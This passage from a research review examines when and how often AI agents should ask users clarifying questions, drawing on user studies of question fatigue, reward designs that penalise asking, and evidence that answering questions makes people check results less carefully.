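All four participants also rated the results higher with PAWNI. Sankar and colleagues call the study exploratory, and with so few people the size of the differences means little. The last row leaves out the conversation with PAWNI itself, so it shows that some of the exchange moved to before the first draft, not that people exchanged fewer messages overall. Besides asking questions, PAWNI draws on stored advice about similar tasks and revises the prompt after testing it, and either could account for some of the improvement.

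### One sitting or several interruptions

Neither of those studies had people answer questions while an agent was working. In the second of their two studies with people, Kwon and colleagues compared two ways for a robot to question someone while looking for an object. In the interleaved version, the robot asked questions at intervals during the search. In the version they call batched, it explored first and then asked its questions one after another. Participants preferred the batched version.

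"Batched" here means that the robot asked its questions in a single sitting, still using each answer to choose the next question. The preference is therefore evidence for grouping interruptions, but it doesn't show that people would rather receive a list of questions in one message. An agent can group its interruptions and still adapt its questions.

The robot asked its questions late in the search, but this isn't a reason to delay every question. Exploring the building was useful whichever cabinet the user wanted, so the robot could wait without committing to a guess. An agent that builds a table on the wrong quarters while it waits may have to redo the work. The experiment's participants were also presumably expecting questions, whereas someone who has gone back to their own work may find a sudden run of them less convenient.

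### What to ask first and what can wait

The evidence supports asking first about anything that determines the next piece of work the agent couldn't easily redo. That usually includes the goal, such as what the user wants to receive and in what format. On short tasks, an agent should settle the goal within its first action or two. On longer tasks, it can first do the preparation that every version of the goal would require.

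An agent needs to learn about prohibitions just as early, even though constraints kept much of their value when given late in the programming tasks. Those scores depend on whether the finished code passes its tests, and a late answer can still help it pass. They wouldn't show that an agent had opened a private file before learning that it shouldn't, which a late answer can't undo.

Questions about where to find data can usually wait until the agent has had a brief look, because it may find the answer itself. They shouldn't wait until halfway through the task, since the benefit of asking them on MCP-Atlas had nearly gone by the 30 percent point. Questions that depend on another answer may have to wait for it. Questions about details that are easy to change, such as the colours in a chart, can wait until the user has a draft.

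For the quarterly report, the agent could open last quarter's version and the finance handbook before asking anything. It could then ask who the report is for, which kind of quarter to use and whether it must leave anything out. If the user says it's for the bank, the agent can ask about the loan terms while she is still in the conversation. It would then write out the complete request and start building the tables.

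### The comparison with real users

None of these experiments compares that plan with the alternatives among people who need the result. Gulati and colleagues supplied facts without interrupting a user, and answering the questions in MT-INFOSEEK imposed no burden. Some test suites also fix the schedule in advance. In *SCICONVBENCH*, Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026) instruct agents to ask only one question per turn, although a scientific request can contain up to ten gaps or contradictions.

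The missing comparison would vary only the schedule of questions, keeping the agent and the information it needs the same. Users would get the questions in one of four ways: all in one message before work starts, one at a time before work starts, in one sitting after the agent has looked around, or separately as each need arises. The tasks should include some with questions that depend on one another and some with independent questions, because the puzzles suggest that the best schedule differs between them.

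Participants would need to bring their own work and be free to leave the conversation. If they have to sit and watch the agent, a question an hour into the job will seem no more disruptive than one at the start. The researchers should record how long people take to reply, how long they take to return to what they were doing, and whether the finished work is right. They could also give half of the agents a complete written brief after the last answer and leave the others with only the conversation. That would show whether an agent that asks its questions one at a time loses some of the benefit when it has to piece the answers together.

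## How many questions people will put up with

Simulated users don't tire of questions, so only studies of people can show how many people will tolerate. The two studies that examined this most closely used search systems older than today's agents.

### Finding a product

For *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, to find products in an online shop. Each participant read a product's description, which then disappeared. The system asked whether particular features were relevant to the product, and participants answered "yes", "no" or "not sure". They saw the system's sixteen best guesses after each answer and could stop whenever they liked.

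One group used a version that replaced their wrong answers with the right ones before choosing the next question. The other group's version used their answers unchanged.

| | Wrong answers corrected | Answers taken as given |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 | 48 |
| Average questions per product | 11.4 | 21 |
| Median questions per product | 7 | 14 |
| Average time per answer | 7.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
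| Answers that contradicted the product description | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Stopped because they had found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

The averages don't establish Zou and colleagues' conclusion that people are willing to answer 11 to 21 questions, but not many more. Most people in the first group stopped because they had found the product, so their average of 11.4 questions mainly measures how long the search took. They might have continued if they had needed to. When asked afterwards, about half of that group said they were willing to answer 6 to 10 questions.

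In the second group, wrong answers meant the system had to ask more questions to find the product. More people gave up, some because they were tired and some because the questions seemed irrelevant. Because there were more questions and they were also less relevant, the comparison can't show which change did more to drive people away.

People didn't make noticeably more mistakes as the questions continued, which is some evidence that long exchanges don't lead to careless answers. People answered a few questions wrong almost every time, perhaps because those questions were ambiguous.

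This experiment is a poor guide to how many questions an agent can ask about delegated work. At seven seconds each, 11.4 questions take about 80 seconds. A single question about a quarterly report could take longer than that if the user has to check something with a colleague. The participants were also paid, had nothing else to do and could see the guesses change after every answer. Someone who has delegated a job usually wants to do other work and may see no progress until the job is finished. But the participants had no use for the product, and people who need a result may be more patient.

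### Good and poor questions in web search

Zou, Sun and colleagues also studied the quality of the questions in *Asking Clarifying Questions*. They had 89 people use a search engine for tasks such as gathering information about the city of Bellevue, Washington. Some saw no clarifying questions. Others saw a box above the search results with a question and up to five answers, which they could click or ignore.

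The researchers wrote the questions by hand and sorted them into three levels of quality. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with a list of places that share the name. A poor one asked what the person wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Found it helpful / unhelpful | Correct pages found per minute | Length of session |
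|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% / 50% | 1.7 | 67 seconds |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 22% / 70% | 1.9 | 69 seconds |
| Only middling ones | 3.63 | 50% / 33% | 1.7 | 56 seconds |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 72% / 12% | 2.0 | 90 seconds |
| One with every search, including good ones | 3.32 | 62% / 28% | 1.4 | 109 seconds |

People were most satisfied, and found correct pages fastest, when the system showed a question only when it had a good one. When it showed a question with every search, they worked more slowly and were about as satisfied as people who saw no questions.

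People who saw only poor questions were the least satisfied. Yet they spent just two seconds longer than people who saw no questions, and they found correct pages slightly faster. They clicked on only 28 percent of the questions and ignored the rest. This suggests that a poor question can annoy people even when it takes almost none of their time.

The evidence for this is modest. Individual ratings varied by more than a point in most groups, which is large compared with the gaps between groups. The paper's tables don't mark the differences in satisfaction as statistically significant, and the study used only four tasks. If the effect is real, it could be stronger with an agent, because people can scroll past a box on a search page but can't easily ignore a question that has stopped the work.

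The order of the questions may matter too. Satisfaction averaged 3.28 in sessions where a good question came before a poor one, and 3.04 where the order was reversed. These categories overlap, because a session with several questions could belong to both, but the result fits the common-sense view that a bad first question makes people take later ones less seriously.

### Questions about people's own health

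In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google (2025) tested newer systems on people with questions of their own. They began with three rounds of interviews in which people discussed their health with experimental chatbots.

In the first round, ten people tried two chatbots meant to help explain their symptoms. One answered straight away and then asked questions. The other had instructions to ask four to ten questions before answering. Eight of the ten people preferred to answer questions first, and several compared the exchange to a real conversation or a visit to the doctor.

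The second round, with 11 people, produced a different result. Only one of the ten people whose replies the researchers describe answered the chatbot's questions directly. The chatbot's answers were long, and the others either overlooked the questions or took them for things to think about. An agent that gets no reply therefore can't assume that its user is tired of questions. In the third round, the team put the answer and the questions in separate columns. Six of the 12 people preferred this layout and four didn't.

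In the final study, 130 people used two chatbots in random order, for at least three minutes each. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, without special instructions. The other was a version trained to seek context, which also showed its current best answer in a separate column. In the conversations that participants shared with the researchers, the standard model asked a question in its first reply about 10 percent of the time, and the context-seeking version did so 96 percent of the time.

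| | Chatbot that sought context | Ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average turns, all conversations | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Average turns, about the cause of symptoms | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Average turns, about anything else | 3.4 | 4.4 (difference could be chance) |

When people compared the two chatbots directly, they found the one that asked for context more helpful and better tailored to their situation. They did not clearly prefer either one for ease of use, efficiency or future use.

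Sayres and colleagues point out that the two chatbots differed in layout too, so the questions may not account for all the difference. People worried about a symptom also have an unusually strong reason to answer questions about it. The study is still good evidence that people will answer several questions before getting what they came for, if they can see why the questions matter.

### Programmers and their agents

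Studies of programmers come closer to delegated work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Fifty-seven percent wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65 percent said they stepped in when it misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. Of those who stepped in for this reason, 66 percent wanted the agent to pause, compared with 40 percent of the rest. People who have had to correct an agent's wrong guesses may be more willing to answer its questions, although the survey can't show that one caused the other.

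The survey suggests that the number of questions people will put up with varies from person to person, though it didn't measure that number. Differences between people accounted for 28 percent of the variation in how independently they let their agents work, while the kind of task accounted for 2 percent. Working independently isn't the same as asking no questions, but the two are close enough that a single limit for all users seems doubtful.

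To test question-asking on real programmers, Sun and colleagues recruited 33 of them to fix software problems with one of three agents, in 300 sessions by the paper's count. One agent was their model, trained on simulated users to ask easy questions and respect people's preferences about being asked. The others were GPT-5 and their model before this training.

The trained agent asked questions in 98 percent of its sessions, compared with 35 percent for the other two. Participants thought it asked about the right number in 79 percent of its sessions, and often complained that the other two asked too few. They rated it 3.75 overall, almost the same as GPT-5's 3.79, even though it fixed 71 percent of the problems and GPT-5 fixed 85 percent. Its good questions may have partly made up for its worse programming.

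Participants also criticised the trained agent for asking questions that were too general, too numerous or repeated, and for returning to the same points when they couldn't supply a detail. They reported more high-effort questions from it than from the other agents, although its training had heavily penalised such questions. The simulated user had evidently underestimated how much effort some questions would take. Real users might find these questions even harder, because the participants could see the full problem description and the correct fix while answering.

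Some irritation comes from having to say the same thing twice. *RecalibrateGPT* (2026) surveyed 12 daily chatbot users about their frustrations, and one theme was having to retype constraints that the chatbot had stopped following. Being asked questions wasn't among the four main themes, but the survey was specifically about corrections people had to retype, so it could easily have missed complaints about questions. An agent that asks for information the user has already given would probably cause similar frustration.

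### How methods put a price on questions

An agent can weigh a question's benefits against its burden on the user only if its designers decide how to measure that burden. They usually set a fixed penalty for every question, limit the number of questions, or rate how much effort each question takes.

Sun and colleagues used effort grades in training. Their agent earned up to 1 point for completing the task, and its questions added or subtracted points:

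reward for questions = 0.05 if all are low effort − 0.1 × (medium-effort questions) − 0.5 × (high-effort questions)

The three approaches can give very different results. In this comparison, the fixed cost of 0.1 and the limit of four questions are invented:

| Method | One easy question | Ten easy questions | One question that requires research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | −0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |
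| Limit | Allowed | Only four allowed | Allowed |
| Effort grades | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.5 |

A fixed penalty per question is the same however hard the question is to answer. Effort grades don't account for the number of questions, so ten easy questions earn the same bonus as one. A limit stops the agent from asking far too many questions, but an agent below the limit has no reason to leave out a poor one.

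Any penalty can also suppress useful questions. In preliminary tests by Sun and colleagues, an agent trained without penalties or the bonus asked an average of 4.65 questions, of which 2.39 were good. With penalties, it asked only 0.81, of which 0.72 were good. The penalties removed almost all the bad questions but also 70 percent of the good ones. Adding the bonus raised the average number of good questions only to 1.02. Telling an agent that its user was busy had a similar drawback in the *LHAW* experiments.

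Designers can rule out pointless questions before weighing the burden on the user. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for coding agents, keeps a question only if different answers would make the finished program behave differently. The user may still be unable to answer a question that passes this test.

The penalty for asking questions can also depend on the user. The 20 preferences that Sun and colleagues assigned to their simulated users included one question at a time, at least three questions, and multiple choice only. If a user wanted no questions, an agent that asked any lost a full point, as much as it could earn by completing the task. A real agent would first have to find out what its user preferred, for instance from a setting or from the user's responses to earlier questions.

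### Users with unusual preferences

Even a well-chosen estimate of how much a question burdens the average user can be unfair to some users. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, show this with a simple mathematical model. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences about the result and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes. Each preference differs from the group's usual one with probability p.

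The system knows how common each group is and how much its members vary, but not which group a particular user belongs to. It asks about k of the preferences, then guesses the rest from the answers. The user's benefit is:

benefit = n − k − (number of wrong guesses)

Answering one question burdens the user as much as one wrong guess does. The system chooses the number of questions that gives the highest average benefit across all users.

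Suppose a quarterly report involves ten choices. Most users want what the board usually gets, while a minority want the opposite on every choice. Assume for simplicity that everyone fits one of these two groups exactly, so one answer reveals all ten preferences.

| Share with unusual preferences | Benefit without asking: usual / unusual users | Average without asking | Everyone's benefit after one question | Better on average |
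|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 / 0 | 9.5 | 9 | Don't ask |
| 20% | 10 / 0 | 8 | 9 | Ask |

Here, asking is better on average if the share of users with unusual preferences multiplied by the number of choices is greater than 1. When that share is 5 percent, the system doesn't ask, which saves everyone else 1 unit each but leaves each unusual user 9 units worse off. When it is 20 percent, the system asks, and four users in five answer a question that only confirms what the system would have guessed.

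If people often depart from their group's tastes, one answer reveals little about the other nine preferences, and when p is close to one half, asking no questions is best on average. Unusual users also fare badly when the groups are clear-cut but very unequal in size. One question would serve these users well, but there are too few of them to raise the average enough to justify asking it.

To give more weight to the people who do worst, Park and colleagues replace the average with a standard measure from economics:

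welfare = average of (benefit^(1 − γ)) ÷ (1 − γ)

When γ is zero, this is the ordinary average. As γ rises, low benefits count for more. At γ = 1, the measure is equivalent to multiplying everyone's benefits together, so a single benefit of zero makes the whole product zero. The system in the example would therefore ask even for the 5 percent.

More concern for the worst-off doesn't always lead to more questions, though. If tastes vary within the groups, there is always some chance that the system will guess every remaining preference wrong, which leaves the user with zero benefit however many questions they answered. Each extra question leaves fewer guesses, which makes it more likely that all of them will be wrong. At very high values of γ, this risk outweighs everything else, and the best number of questions falls back to zero.

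The researchers also tried the idea on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people. They counted each person's top two as liked and the rest as not liked, and treated each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. On average, people did best with four questions. The best number was nine with γ at 5, and all ten with γ at 10. One or two questions did not raise the average, so a system that looked only one question ahead would have stopped too soon.

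The model assumes that every user finds every question equally burdensome, which Park and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. It also assumes that the system has accurate figures for how common each set of preferences is, although language models' estimates of such probabilities are often wrong.

### Too many questions or pointless ones

Methods that subtract a penalty for each question assume that irritation comes mainly from the number of questions, while those that filter or grade questions assume that it comes mainly from questions that seem pointless or difficult. The choice of assumption affects whether asking is better in the report's example, where 20 percent of users are unusual. Asking is better if every question subtracts 1 unit. But if a question that turns out to be unnecessary irritates people enough to subtract 3 units, the usual users end up with 7 and the average falls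 to 7.4. Not asking is then better, with an average of 8.

The web-search ratings support the view that pointlessness matters more, as does Tix's pilot study, in which people disliked being asked for details they could easily fill in later. The health interviews also fit it, since most people in the first round were happy to answer at least four questions that seemed relevant. The interruption study by Mark and colleagues is evidence against it, because interruptions raised people's stress whether or not they concerned what people were working on. However, those interruptions didn't help people finish their own task, and a question from an agent may be easier to forgive if it leads to a better result.

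To separate the two explanations, researchers could recruit people with complicated tasks of their own and randomly assign them to three groups:

| Questions | If only the number matters | If only pointlessness matters |
|---|---|---|
| Three useful ones | Little irritation | Little irritation |
| Six useful ones | More irritation | Little irritation |
| Three useful and three pointless ones | As much as with six useful ones | More irritation |

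A question would count as pointless if every likely answer led the agent to the same result. All the questions should take about the same time to answer, or the effects of pointlessness and difficulty would be mixed together. Users can't see what the agent would have done otherwise, so half of each group should get a short reason with each question, such as "Your last two reports used different quarters." If the reasons reduced irritation, agents could annoy people less by explaining their questions, without asking fewer.

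The experiment should run for several weeks, because people may enjoy answering questions while the agent is new to them. Researchers should collect ratings and record how often people skip questions, abandon tasks or turn the questions off. They should also report separately on users whose requirements differ from the agent's usual guess, because a question that seems pointless to most users may be the only way for these users to get the right report.

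## Whether answering questions makes people check the result less

A question that users are glad to answer may still do harm if it makes them less careful with the result. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people, most of whom used AI tools daily or weekly. Half answered two clarifying questions before an assistant made its recommendation, and half got the recommendation straight away.

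### Choosing a smart lock

Each participant worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as renting an apartment or booking dinner for six. In one of them, they had to choose a smart lock, get it fitted and give a neighbour access to look after a cat. Each part came with a stated requirement and a preference that the instructions left open:

| Part | Stated requirement | What the assistant could ask | Fault in some responses |
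|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | The price includes a keypad | Replace the whole lock, or keep the deadbolt and add a box inside the door? | The keypad costs extra |
| Fitting | Finished within a week | Fit it yourself, or pay someone? | A bracket takes two weeks to arrive |
| Access | The neighbour can get in on all eleven days | Leave access on throughout, or approve each visit? | Access ends after seven days |

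The assistant asked about two of the three parts. Every question had two options, each with a benefit and a drawback.

Suppose the assistant asks about fitting, and the participant chooses to fit the lock herself. She then reads a response of about 200 words, with a paragraph on each part. The paragraph on fitting recommends that she do it herself, at no charge, and mentions that the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive. This follows her preference but misses the one-week deadline. The requirements are still on the screen, so she can catch the fault by checking the response against them. She then either accepts the whole response or marks the paragraphs she wants changed and writes what she would ask for.

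The researchers had language models write the paragraphs in advance and checked each one. Of every three responses, one met every requirement and the other two had one fault each. For participants who answered questions, one fault was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in the part it hadn't. Each fault appeared equally often in both positions, so the results can't be due to some faults being easier to spot. Participants who got no questions received the same kinds of response, but the assistant picked between the two preferences at random.

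### Less time and more acceptance

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Average time deciding what to change | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, all responses | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct responses | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty responses | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty responses where people named the fault | 38% | 30% (difference could be chance) |

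People who had answered questions read faster and accepted more responses, whether or not the responses were correct. The gap in acceptance between correct and faulty responses was about the same in both groups, at 22 and 24 points. By this measure, the questions made people more likely to accept a response but no worse at telling correct ones from faulty ones.

Some of the extra acceptance was justified. When the assistant asked no questions, it guessed people's preferences, so people had good reason to request changes even when the response met every requirement. They asked for something that suited them better in 19 percent of cases without questions, compared with 11 percent after questions.

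The same thing inflates the difference for faulty responses. Without questions, people turned down 61 percent of these but named the fault in only 38 percent, so in 23 percent they objected to something else. After questions, they turned down 48 percent, named the fault in 30 percent and objected to something else in 18 percent. So only about 8 of the 13 points come from people naming the fault less often, and that 8-point difference was not statistically significant.

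The evidence is stronger when the comparison is between the parts the assistant asked about and the parts it didn't. These figures are for faulty responses only:

| | No questions | Questions, fault in a part not asked about | Questions, fault in a part asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole response | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Accepted the faulty paragraph | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Named the fault | 38% | 37% | 23% |

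When the fault was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about, people who had answered questions caught it about as often as people who hadn't, despite spending less time. They did much worse when the fault was in a part they had just discussed. Zheng and colleagues didn't test the first comparison statistically, but they found significant differences between the two kinds of fault on all three measures.

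After the experiment, the researchers explained each fault and asked whether people had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed still accepted the faulty paragraph 24 percent of the time. Those who said they had only suspected a problem accepted it 90 percent of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing. Hindsight may have influenced these answers, but evidently a vague doubt rarely led people to ask for a change.

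### Conversational grounding

Zheng and colleagues explain the results partly by conversational grounding, the process by which people establish that they have understood each other. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives an example in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". Her answer shows him that she understood the question, so they can move on. People stop checking that they understand each other when their understanding is "sufficient for current purposes", and they try to minimize the total work of the conversation.

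In the smart-lock task, the grounding works like this:

1. the assistant asks who will fit the lock;
2. the participant says that she will;
3. the response recommends that she fit it herself, which shows that the assistant took in her answer;
4. she treats the fitting as settled and doesn't compare it with the deadline.

Her conclusion in the third step is correct, because the assistant did use her answer, but she makes a mistake in the fourth. Grounding establishes what someone meant, and a response can fully reflect that meaning and still get something else wrong.

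The participants' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, fit this account:

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant understood my requirements and preferences | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| I was satisfied with the assistant | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| I had many requirements and preferences to keep track of | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| I needed to double-check the plans | 5.7 | 5.1 |

General trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups, even though people who answered questions checked less. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice about what to do. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that people check a chatbot's answers out of routine, however much they trust it. Someone with such a routine might skip the check when the matter already seems settled. The trust result isn't entirely clear-cut, though,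 since 81 percent of the people who answered questions agreed that being asked had made them trust the final response more.

### Other explanations

The questions also changed the response itself, which makes the cause harder to identify. A paragraph on a part the assistant had asked about always matched the participant's choice, while a paragraph on the remaining part followed an option picked at random. People may have been less critical of the first kind because it gave them what they wanted, rather than because they had answered a question about it.

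*Vibe Visualizing* (2026) suggests that answering questions can make people check the result less, although the study did not involve clarifying questions. People with little experience of making charts used ChatGPT to produce them. The charts averaged 2.4 design flaws, yet people rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5 and rarely checked the output. One reason they gave for trusting ChatGPT was that it seemed to follow their instructions.

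Familiarity may explain some of the time saved, since people who had answered questions had already thought about two of the three parts. It doesn't explain as easily why they overlooked more faults in those parts.

Researchers could separate the effect of the conversation from that of the personalised response by collecting preferences a week earlier, then giving some people a personalised response without asking them anything on the day. If those people were as uncritical as the people who were asked questions, an agent that remembers its users' preferences would carry the same risk as one that asks.

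### How much better the result has to be

The experiment deliberately gave both groups the same number of faulty responses. Outside it, a good question should reduce the number of faults, so the number that slip through depends on two things:

faulty results accepted = share of results that are faulty × share of faulty results that users accept

Suppose an agent that asks no questions produces 40 faulty reports in every 100, and its users accept 39 percent of the faulty ones, as in the experiment. They then accept about 16 faulty reports. If users accept 52 percent after answering questions, the agent has to produce no more than 30 faulty reports to keep them from accepting more than that. Asking questions therefore leaves users better off only if it prevents more than a quarter of the faulty reports the agent would otherwise produce.

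Some questions in earlier experiments would pass this test. In the *LHAW* tool-use tasks, asking cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures by more than half, but CLARITI's questions cut the coding agent's failures by less than a fifth. These comparisons are rough because users of those agents might not accept faulty work at the same rates.

Questions can prevent only the errors that come from missing information. An agent that asks which quarters to include in a table may get them right and still use unaudited figures, even though the user has already said the figures must be audited. Seeing the right quarters may then make the user less likely to notice that the figures are unaudited.

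### Questions that ask people to check

Other questions are meant to make people think about an answer before accepting it. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions from an AI made people more likely to follow its correct suggestions and less likely to follow its wrong ones.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) had less clear results. The study had 214 participants and used five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. The researchers planted errors in three of the tasks. Some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if its most important step changed, some did both and some did neither.

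People who examined the assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered a change to the plan, but not significantly fewer than people who got no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate judgments than no questions. The paper's conclusion that these questions reduce overreliance is therefore doubtful. People who have to answer a question before accepting a result may still miss what is wrong with it.

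### What satisfaction ratings miss

Participants in *Is That Clear?* rated the usefulness of the questions at 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10. 91 percent found them relevant, and only 17 percent thought answering took extra effort. By the standards of the fatigue studies, these were good questions. Yet people were more satisfied with the assistant that asked them than with one that didn't, even though both made the same number of mistakes, and they caught fewer mistakes in the parts the assistant had asked about.

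A rise in satisfaction after an agent starts asking questions is therefore weak evidence that its work has improved. The health study by Sayres and colleagues has this limitation, because the researchers didn't measure whether the chatbots' answers were right or how carefully people checked them.

Ratings partly reflect the quality of a response. Zheng and colleagues found that people rated faulty responses 0.35 points less useful than correct ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. But they rated a faulty response 0.28 points higher if the assistant had asked about the part with the fault, which nearly cancels that penalty. Ratings also matched performance in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where people solving problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, gave the highest ratings to an AI that explained its answers and also did best with it.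 Even so, they rejected fewer than half of its wrong answers.

A fair test of an agent's questions would measure user satisfaction, the share of results that are correct, and the share of faulty results that users accept. Researchers can measure the last of these by planting faults, as Zheng and colleagues did, provided that they correct the faults before anyone acts on the results.

### Keeping people alert

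Zheng and colleagues make three suggestions for designers, none of which they tested.

The first is to show users what the questions settled and what they didn't. An agent could write, "I used fiscal quarters, as you chose. I checked that the figures are audited, but I assumed you want all the subsidiaries." Zheng and colleagues warn against only marking a topic as covered, which could make people even less likely to check it.

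They also suggest that the agent check its work more thoroughly in the parts it asked about, since users are least likely to find faults there. This takes none of the user's time, and the agent already knows which parts those are. However, an agent that misread a requirement may misread it again when it checks.

Their remaining suggestion is to ask the user a question after giving the answer, such as asking them to compare a proposed schedule with the deadline. This would add to the user's burden, so they would save it for matters where a mistake would be serious. The mixed results from Ghosh and colleagues are a reason to test the question's wording before relying on it.

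The size of the problem in real use is still unknown. Participants wouldn't have to live with the lock they chose, and the researchers supplied the requirements. Someone whose own cat depends on the neighbour getting in might check the dates more carefully. But the faults were also fairly easy to spot, because the requirements were beside the response. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement, but only one spotted a factual error, which participants had to open the sources to find.
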